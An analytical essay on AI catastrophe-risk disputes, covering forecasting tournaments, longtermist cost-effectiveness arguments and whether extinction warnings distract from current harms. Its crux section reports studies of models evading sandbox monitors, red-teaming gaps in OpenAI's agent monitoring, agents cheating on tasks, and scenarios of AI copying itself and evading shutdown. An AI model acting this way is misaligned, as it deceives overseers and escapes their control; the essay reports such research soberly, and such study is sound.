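If the four results were independent, they would together be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But they are closer to a single test, because faster progress in language models drove all four. Any one result favours the experts by a factor of between two and four. That is still evidence that the experts better understood the pace of AI progress, though it doesn't show whether rapid AI progress is deadly.

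Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the scored questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. A simple forecast of no change was at least as accurate as the typical individual forecaster's. The sceptics' habit of expecting slow change therefore helped their accuracy on many subjects but hurt it on AI.

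The most important result for this dispute is that participants who did better on the short-run questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero. So far, a good record of forecasting benchmarks and hydrogen prices gives little guidance about whose estimate for 2100 to trust. More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

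The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey. In June 2026, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute repeated a question it had put to the panel in 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked how likely AI is to directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. Repeating such questions directly tests whether superforecasters change their minds, which the sceptics had named as their best crux.

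Narrower questions may be easier to make progress on. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several named abilities, one of which was matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Evaluators can give a model that test, so the higher estimate is tied to something measurable. Preventing such an epidemic would matter to people on both sides of the dispute, even though it would fall far short of extinction.

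### The cruxes in December 2026

Several of the events from the 2023 project have happened or come close. The table shows what each group said about them. Before the groups considered any of these events, their median forecasts of catastrophe were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
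| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI out-forecasts a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | 26% | 0.20% |
| Evaluators find that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Computing needed for a top benchmark score falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.30% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
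| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.10% |

The mathematical question was answered more than three years early, in November 2026, when a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the problems on the list. Both groups had thought this unlikely, yet by their own account it should barely affect their estimates of catastrophe. Neither group's view of the danger depended on whether AI could do this, so the proof is weak evidence about that danger.

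The best bots now forecast nearly as well as professionals. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by about 20 points.

Efficiency has improved quickly but smoothly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That is a fall of roughly 19% a month, compared with the 99% the crux requires. This looks nothing like the runaway self-improvement that worried both groups, although Epoch measured cost rather than computing power, and an average can hide a sudden jump.

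The third row matters most, and the evidence on it is partial. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent models evaded detection more often than earlier ones if the monitor saw only their actions. This is evidence about evading control, but the models were following instructions and the sandboxes were weak. The crux also requires models to copy themselves and acquire resources in realistic conditions.

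METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes how two researchers, in three weeks, found several ways an AI agent could avoid the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own agents. When the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a form of training by trial and error. The researchers did not show that any agent had used these gaps. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to those runs for its most capable models. A concerned reader will notice that a leading company had left the gap open, while a sceptic will notice that it acted when outsiders pointed it out.

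Misbehaviour in ordinary tasks is common in some models and rare in others. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security company Gray Swan tested how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. The rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating shows that a model will break rules to get a result, which fits one of the concerned group's theories about how training goes wrong. But the sceptics asked for evidence that AI seeks power, and a model can cheat on a task without seeking power. The low rate for one of the most capable models suggests that models don't have to cheat more as they become more capable.

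Some evidence of which way the safety researchers are leaning is available before 2030. Paul Christiano, one of the five on the list, told an audience in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. A takeover need not be a catastrophe as the study defined it, but his statement is not the reassurance that would have lowered the concerned group's forecasts to 6%.

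The two groups' predictions differ more on compulsory testing than on any other event in the study. By 4 December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI before it and had passed none of them, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. If a law did require testing, the median participant in each group would not change their forecast of catastrophe, though they may still have thought testing useful. Most participants seem to have considered why a government would pass such a law. It might do so because AI had become more alarming, and that bad news could cancel out the safety gained from testing.

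Forecast dates for advanced AI have moved much earlier. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026). Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg (November 2026). These forecasts use different definitions, and some come from people who build AI or have long expected it soon. Even so, the probabilities are far higher than the 1% chance superforecasters gave in 2022 that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030.

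If AI arrives that soon, the sceptics lose one of their reasons for doubting that it will cause a catastrophe. Some argued that 2100 was too early for dangerous AI, and one said his view would be substantially different for later centuries. Evidence about the pace of progress doesn't test their other reasons, which are that AI may not aim to harm people, that killing everyone is hard, and that society will respond.

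### Unfamiliarity with the arguments

Sceptics may be less worried about an AI catastrophe because they have never encountered the arguments for concern. Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Even so, 78% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

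This correlation cannot show who is right. Learning the arguments may make people worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about them. Similarly, people who know the vocabulary of astrology probably believe in it more than people who don't, but that isn't evidence for astrology. An experimenter could test whether the arguments are persuasive by teaching the concepts to a random half of a group of experts and seeing whether their forecasts changed, but this wouldn't show whether the arguments are sound.

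The 2023 collaboration comes closer to such an experiment than Field's survey does. Its eleven sceptics read the main arguments, questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere, and could explain instrumental convergence by the end, but their median forecast moved by only 0.02 percentage points. Unfamiliarity with the arguments therefore does not explain their calm. It may still explain some of the calm Field found, because the organisers picked the sceptics for their firm views, which makes them unrepresentative of AI experts.

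### What should move each side by 2030

Each side can be held to the conditional forecasts its participants made. A sceptic should become much more worried if independent evaluators show that AI can copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown in realistic conditions. By the sceptics' own figures, their median forecast of catastrophe should also rise about tenfold if an AI deliberately swings an election, or if two AI disasters occur within three years and the second is much larger than the first.

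Those who are already concerned should become less so if evaluators look hard for these abilities in increasingly capable models and keep failing to find them. The median forecast would fall only slightly, from 25% to about 23%. Even that depends on good tests, because if models can hide what they are able to do, a failure to find these abilities may reflect the limits of the test more than those of the model. A theoretical solution to the problem of controlling AI would lower the median much further, to 2%, if most people who had thought carefully about it agreed that it should work, but the group gave this only a 5% chance.

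The absence of a catastrophe so far is much weaker evidence. Suppose someone thinks the risk by 2100 is equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%. If the 20% is spread evenly over the years, the chance of a catastrophe between mid-2023 and the end of 2030 is only about 2%, and under the lower figure it is smaller still. Getting through those years without a catastrophe should therefore lower this person's confidence in the higher figure only from 50% to about 49.5%. A catastrophe would favor the higher figure, but there might be nobody left to record it.

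Forecasts of near-term catastrophe are easier to test. If the pessimistic theory instead puts a 30% chance on catastrophe within three years, and three years pass without one, confidence in the theory should fall from 50% to about 41%. Anyone who warns of catastrophe by 2029 should state a probability now, and should lower their confidence in the reasoning behind it if 2029 ends without one.

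## Whether action now can change the far future

A new safety law can help people in the year 5000 only if its effects last that long, and legislators can act for those people's sake only if they can foresee the effects. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore wrote that no rational person would rely on a forecast beyond "a few centuries at most". In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney quotes Moore and quantifies the concern.

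An action matters in the far future only if the state it brings about lasts and the state it prevents would also have lasted. If campaigners win a legal right that would otherwise have come 50 years later, the right may last forever, but their victory makes a difference for only 50 years. Preventing extinction is a more promising aim because both survival and extinction can last a very long time.

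### How slowly effects must fade

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is a very cost-effective health programme that saves about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is research that slightly raises the chance that civilisation still exists in 1,000 years. He counts only the research's benefits after that date.

Later events can cancel those benefits. Another catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place. Suppose such events happen at a steady rate of *r* a year. If humanity stays on Earth, the expected benefit of the research is roughly:

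**p × v ÷ r**

Here *p* is the increase in the chance of survival and *v* is the value of civilisation per year, which Tarsney sets at 6 billion healthy years. He deliberately sets *p* very low, at 2 in 100 trillion. He supposes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, the chance of survival would rise by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour. If *r* is one in a million, the research yields 120 healthy years, compared with the health programme's 10,000. The research yields more only if *r* is below about 1 in 83 million.

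The result is very different if humanity settles space. Tarsney assumes that settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light and that an average star supports 300 million people. The number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of time, so later centuries are worth far more than early ones. The research is then the better option if *r* is below 0.0135% a year, or about 1.3% a century.

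| Yearly chance that a later event cancels the effect | Benefit on Earth, as a multiple of the health programme | Benefit with space settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

These thresholds depend heavily on *p*. Greaves and MacAskill's guess about AI spending implies that $1 million lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100 million, 500,000 times Tarsney's figure. If we use their guess and assume that effects also fade at rate *r* during the first thousand years, the research has the higher expected value on Earth alone when *r* is below about 0.14% a year, or 13% a century. Better evidence on what safety spending achieves could therefore matter as much as evidence on how long its effects last.

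### When tiny chances decide

Nobody knows the true value of *r*, so Tarsney averages over the possibilities. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that *r* is as low as one in a million. The probability of both is one in a million, but that possibility alone makes the research 47 times as valuable as the health programme. A further one-in-a-million chance that settlers fill space with happy digital minds raises the figure to about 160 billion times.

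One anonymous reviewer thought the chance of Tarsney's most extravagant scenarios might be as low as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make their contribution negligible. Tarsney thinks this estimate is overconfident, but admits that choosing such numbers is partly subjective.

Many people think it is a mistake to let chances this small decide the matter. If *p* has its low value, a donor who funds the research forgoes saving 333 lives for about a 1 in 50 quintillion chance of bringing about the space future that justifies the choice. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny chances of enormous value outweigh near-certain benefits.

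Defenders of fanaticism, such as the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, reply that fanaticism is hard to reject without accepting something worse. Suppose someone can save a thousand people for certain. A 99% chance of saving a million seems better, and a 98% chance of saving a billion seems better still. If a large enough increase in the number saved can always make up for a slightly lower chance, a long series of such steps leads to a tiny chance of saving an enormous number. Anyone who would still rather save the thousand must either reject one of the steps or deny that "better than" carries over from step to step.

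Evidence cannot settle the argument about fanaticism, but it can show whether a policy depends on it. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, a $10 billion programme lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000, a reduction few people would call too small to consider. At Tarsney's rate, it lowers the risk by 2 in 10 billion. Someone who rejects fanaticism could support the programme in the first case and oppose it in the second.

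### Why high risk can make prevention less valuable

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that, for longtermists, the more danger humanity is in, the less it can be worth spending on survival, though people usually assume the opposite.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving this century, a 64% chance of surviving the next one too, and so on. The expected number of further centuries is:

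**0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4**

Now suppose governments remove all of this century's risk but none of the risk in later centuries. Humanity is then certain to survive this century, and its prospects afterward are the same as before, so the expected number of centuries it survives rises from 4 to 1 + 4 = 5. The gain would also be one century if the risk were 0.1% per century, since the expected number would rise from 999 to 1,000.

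This changes the earlier comparison with bednets. Greaves and MacAskill estimated that $100 spent on AI safety saves 100 lives if the future holds 100 trillion people. But if the risk is 20% a century and each century has 10 billion lives, surviving this one secures an expected five centuries, or 50 billion lives. The same $100 then saves 0.05 lives, only twice as many as bednets. If the risk is 1% a century, the $100 saves one life, or 40 times as many as bednets.

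Thorstad considers several ways to defend the longtermist conclusion. If humanity cut the risk by a tenth in every future century, it would still gain only five-ninths of a century. Rapid growth in the value of each century helps more. If that value grows with the cube of time, as it might during space settlement, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 60 present centuries when the risk is 20% and about 75 million when it is 0.2%. A high risk therefore still greatly weakens the case.

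None of this weakens the case for protecting people alive today, and Thorstad accepts that some safety measures may be worth their cost for that reason alone.

### The reply that the danger is temporary

Many longtermists believe humanity is living through a brief dangerous period, which the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils". They expect the risk to fall and stay low if people survive it. If they are right, surviving this century would secure a very long future.

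Thorstad's table shows how many centuries humanity gains by cutting this century's risk by a tenth, if the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

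The reply therefore works only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. Toby Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but does not explain how wisdom would reduce the risk by that much. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts that richer societies will spend more on safety, but it treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence.

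Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, because it raises too many questions for one paper. For that to happen, control of the first very capable systems would have to remain effective as companies built more powerful ones. AI would also have to make engineered pandemics and wars much less likely, without creating equally dangerous new weapons. To bring the risk down from 20% to 0.1% a century, AI would have to cut it by 99.5% and keep it that low for thousands of years.

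Someone who doubts all this may still have to give it some weight. A 10% chance that the danger ends after two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% would by itself add 16 centuries to the average gain. The average gain stays below one century only if the chance of this scenario is below about 0.6%. Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt the scenario, but they hardly justify a probability that low.

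### Mistakes in published calculations

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) finds that well-known estimates treat averting one catastrophe as if it secured the whole future. Nick Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, because Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives over a billion years. But for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be below about 2 in a million, which is roughly 100,000 times lower than a risk of 20% per century.

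Thorstad also reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1%. They left out other threats that might destroy humanity anyway, and assumed that the spending would cut the risk in every future century. The table shows the estimate with the first problem corrected, and then with both corrected.

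| Chance of biological extinction per century | Published cost per year of life | With a total risk of 20% a century | If the spending also helps only this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–2% | Under $5 | $50–200 | $250–1,000 |
| 0.005–0.014% | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |
| 0.00016–0.008% | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $60,000–3.1 million |

The best global health programmes buy a year of life for about $100, less than every figure in the last column. If the total risk is 1% a century, the last figure in the middle row falls to $1,800–5,000. Many governments would consider that good value, though health programmes would still do more good per dollar. Thorstad's remaining criticism is that such estimates assume a large, steady population, while standard demographic models give a significant chance that the population will fall well below a billion.

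His own work contains a similar slip. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) argues that long-term effects should decide few choices, but makes an exception for the US survey that found about 95% of large near-Earth asteroids for $70 million. He puts its cost at about $7 per future life, assuming 10¹³ future lives, one large impact every 600,000 years, and a one-in-a-million chance that an impact kills everyone. Those numbers give about $42,000 per life, which is less cost-effective than bednets. The $7 figure leaves out how rare impacts are. With 10¹⁸ future lives, the cost would be 42 cents per life, so even this example depends on a very large number of future lives.

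The asteroid survey still has an advantage over most policies because astronomers can predict where asteroids will go and extinction would be permanent. Thorstad thinks most actions have little chance of a large lasting effect, and that their possible good and bad effects largely cancel out. People may also be unaware of the few actions that would do better. AI safety policies also try to prevent something permanent, but nobody can predict their effects as reliably as an asteroid's path.

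### Cluelessness

People cannot use a policy's lasting effects to decide whether to adopt it, however large those effects are, if they cannot tell whether they will be good or bad. Philosophers call this problem "cluelessness". In a 2016 paper, Hilary Greaves distinguished harmless cases from serious ones. Driving to the shops may change which people exist centuries from now, but there is no reason to expect the change to be for the worse, so the driver can ignore it. In serious cases, people have good reasons to expect large effects, both good and bad, and no way to weigh them against each other.

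Research on making AI obey its developers could prevent a loss of control, but it could also make AI more profitable and speed up a dangerous race. Suppose the evidence is consistent with anything from lowering the risk of extinction by 2 in a million to raising it by 1 in a million. If 100 trillion future lives are at stake, the expected effect ranges from 200 million lives saved to 100 million lost. Andreas Mogensen and others have studied what people should do when they can justify only a range of probabilities. On some theories, neither funding the research nor refusing to fund it is better. Tarsney's result does not resolve this problem, because he assumes that people can assign a precise probability to every outcome.

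Cluelessness about long-run effects does not automatically favour work on present harms. Bednets also change population and economic growth, and nobody knows how those changes will affect the world a thousand years later. A person who wants the best total consequences is therefore just as clueless about bednets as about actions aimed at the far future. But a regulator who compensates victims because the state wronged them has a reason that does not depend on the far future.

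Research could narrow the range in some cases. Historians of AI could trace which safety methods companies used to build more capable products, and how much sooner those products appeared as a result. A few years of this work might show that one kind of safety research clearly reduces danger and another does not.

### Effects that lasted for centuries

In persistence studies, economists look for old events that still shape people's lives. Thorstad's review of the field includes several large shocks that had surprisingly little lasting effect. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after the bombing of Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least bombed areas.

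Other studies report effects that lasted much longer. Places where farmers adopted the plough early may still have a stricter division of labour between men and women. The African regions that lost the most people to the slave trade may still have lower social trust and weaker economies.

The economist Morgan Kelly has challenged the statistics behind many such findings. Neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, so a hundred districts may provide far fewer than a hundred independent observations. Ordinary statistical tests then show strong links between unrelated things. When Kelly replaced the historical variable in published studies with artificial noise that varied smoothly across the map, the noise often explained the modern data at least as well.

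Even a sound result would show only that an effect lasted, not that anyone could have foreseen it. The first farmers to use ploughs did not intend to affect women's lives in the twenty-first century. A better study would list hundreds of past reforms and disasters before looking at their later effects, record what people expected at the time, and then measure how many effects lasted. Much of the data already exists, so this might take five or ten years. If almost all effects faded within decades, that would weaken the case for reforming institutions to benefit the far future much more than it would weaken the case for preventing extinction.

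### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Tarsney knows of no set of forecasts looking more than a century ahead that could be used to measure accuracy. Old predictions are a poor substitute, since Open Philanthropy found that they are often too vague to score. The best direct evidence covers 25 years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) provides it, using forecasts by specialists and well-informed generalists. They predicted which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, in 1988 and 1997, and which borders would change, in 1997.

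*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* gives further forecasting scores. A score of 1 means that forecasters always gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that did not, and guessing would score 0.5. On nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.98 over five years and 0.97 over 25, while generalists' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. Scores fell more on borders, from about 0.86 to 0.75 for both groups, and specialists had no advantage there.

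The evidence is limited because only 15 forecasters counted as nuclear specialists and only three of the countries in the study, India, Pakistan and North Korea, openly acquired nuclear weapons. Tetlock and his colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they warn against sweeping conclusions.

The specialists also put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11%, and the generalists put it at 18%. No war came, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had. For the full century, the two groups gave almost the same estimates, 40% and 42%. The specialists' better record on nuclear weapons therefore doesn't help narrow the estimate for the century, a question that resolves in 2097.

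Tetlock and colleagues discuss running a new forecasting tournament from 2024 to 2049. To help with this dispute, the tournament should ask forecasters what a policy would change as well as what will happen, because a forecaster may correctly predict that a country will not build a bomb without knowing whether sanctions made the difference. Questions about AI rules could have answers within five years, but even a good forecasting record in 2049 would cover only 25 years, a fortieth of Tarsney's first thousand years.

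### Whether AI could make institutions permanent

History may be a poor guide if AI changes how long institutions can last. A permanent AI-backed dictatorship would need an AI that keeps the same goals. The regime could store exact copies of those goals, compare the copies and repair any errors. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years if it first became powerful enough to defeat any rival.

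In theory, a regime might use AI to lock in its goals, but nobody has yet observed an institution that does this. An AI may interpret even a perfectly stored goal differently in new circumstances. The regime must also replace its systems as technology improves, and its goals could change with each replacement. If the chance of a change is 1% each time, the goals have a 37% chance of surviving 100 replacements, but only a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. For an even chance of surviving 1,000, the chance of a change must be below about 0.07% each time.

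Researchers could test part of this within a few years by having AI systems train their own successors and checking whether the goals change. If goals changed in one out of ten replacements, lock-in would look much less likely with current methods. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.07% would take about 4,300 replacements without a failure. A laboratory test would still leave out rebellions, rival states and people inside the regime who want to change it.

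Longtermists worry that AI could make a dictatorship permanent, and some of them hope that it could keep humanity safe for thousands of years. Both outcomes depend on AI systems keeping the same goals for a very long time. If those goals tend to drift, a permanent dictatorship is less likely, but so is a lasting end to the dangerous period.

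## Whether attention to catastrophe takes resources from current harms

The calculations so far mostly count the money catastrophe policies cost. Many critics also make the distraction claim, that warnings of extinction use up limited public and political attention. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in June 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The UK House of Lords has also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

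The claim can mean at least three things:

- Warnings of catastrophe make the public less worried about current harms.
- They draw money and talent away from work on current harms.
- They push current harms out of laws and out of the remits of public agencies.

Any of these could be true while the others are false, and each is hard to check because it is a claim about cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the idea that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and so distracts from current harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made more people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did attract money, more investment in AI would not necessarily mean less work on its harms.

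### Public concern

The best evidence concerns whether attention to catastrophe reduces public concern about current harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

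One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate dangers, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

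The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed the average rating.

| Rating | Scale | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | **+0.28** (February) | **+0.25** |
| AI's capability to cause current harms | 1–5 | **+0.18** (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of current harms | 1–10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of current harms | 1–10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

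Only the results in bold remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if the headlines had no effect.

The fall of 0.42 points in May is the only sign of distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. It did not recur in June, when Hoes and Gilardi had more participants and asked each to rate more statements. The June figures are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. Participants in June also rated current harms well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, and rated the two about equally for impact.

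The experiments measured people's opinions just after they had read five headlines, so they are weak evidence about the effect of months of news coverage. Participants could also rate every danger as serious without having to choose between them, as a minister with a fixed budget must, and none of them was awarding grants or drafting bills. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", but they test only whether attention to catastrophe reduces public concern about current harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes makes the more careful claim that talking about distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

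Search records cover a longer period. In late 2023, an AI governance researcher who leans towards prioritising catastrophic risks posted a review on the Effective Altruism Forum. It drew on web searches, social media followers, grants, policies and a comparison with environmentalism. The researcher thought none of these was conclusive on its own.

The reviewer's statistical model found no clear effect of interest in existential risk on searches for most of 14 topics. More interest in existential risk was associated with fewer searches for "copyright", but with more for Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The model assumes that nothing outside it drives both kinds of search, which the reviewer admits is false. Bender and other critics also gained Twitter followers faster during the wave of warnings in spring 2023, as one would expect if a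 public dispute draws attention to both sides.

### Which warnings move people

If warnings of extinction drew attention away from other concerns, we would at least expect people to find them compelling. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested this on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, to find out which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each participant answered 15 questions, each asking them to pick the most and least compelling of four messages.

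Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health scored lower, and existential risk scored lowest overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, and it ranked only fourth even among 18- to 24-year-olds.

The method ranks messages against one another and does not show that any of them would get people to act. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and they rarely connected the problem to politics. Three messages per theme is also a small sample, so one odd message about an AI therapist lowered the overall mental health score.

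The low score still makes it unlikely that extinction warnings displace other worries among voters. But Trippenbach and colleagues, who take extinction risk seriously, point out that elites and institutions largely decide policy on issues the public ranks low, including AI. Any distraction may instead occur among foundations, ministers and their advisers, whom neither study tested.

### Money and talent

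The forum reviewer found no sign in 2023 that funders were abandoning work on current harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from about $114,000 a year under its 2021 grant. DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, also received more per year than before. These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but foundations can take many months to change what they fund.

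Both kinds of funding have grown since then. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years for work on AI in democracy, education, culture, labour and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Most of this work concerns people's lives now. The coalition's shared fund made its first grants in May 2026, totalling a little over $18 million, according to Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund* (2026).

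Money for AI safety is growing much faster. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main funders and gives best guesses of their spending, which add up to roughly $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. The totals count some money twice, and the $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. They are still far above the $100 million a year that the ten foundations promised, although other foundations, universities and governments also pay for work on current harms.

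Whether AI safety funding diverts money from current harms depends on where that money would otherwise have gone, so a funding gap alone does not prove diversion. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that nearly all the big safety funders had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had brought in little money from funders who had switched to safety. Ford and MacArthur did not switch from current harms to safety. Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes, so its extra spending on AI may well come at the expense of causes outside AI.

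In one respect, attention to catastrophe has directed resources toward current harms. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI and biosecurity companies to reduce catastrophic risk, and by default it donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep its policy funding free of any financial interest. It expects such investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Nobody knows what the shares will be worth, but if the companies do well, some of this money will pay for bednets.

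The OpenAI Foundation is a harder case because nobody outside it knows whether it would have spent more on current harms if its leaders had never worried about catastrophe. The foundation is new to the field, and Manifund expects it to give $250 million in 2026. Its programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and model safety, but also AI's impact on young people.

There is less evidence about talent. *Big bang, low bar* mentions a Washington Post article on how Stanford and other elite universities "became fixated on the AI apocalypse". Some of those students might otherwise have audited hiring software, but others might have joined a bank or built AI products. *Brainrot* (2026) suggests several reasons why companies and academics study some AI risks more than others, including legal duties, profit and how easy a threat is to identify. Legal duties favour work on discrimination and harmful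 content, since companies that break the law can face fines. *Brainrot* says these explanations still need testing.

### Laws and public agencies

If concern about catastrophe had displaced current harms in law, catastrophe should take up a large share of official documents. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used a language model's classification of 684 US federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, proposed laws, executive orders and agency papers.

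| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud and scams | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
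| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

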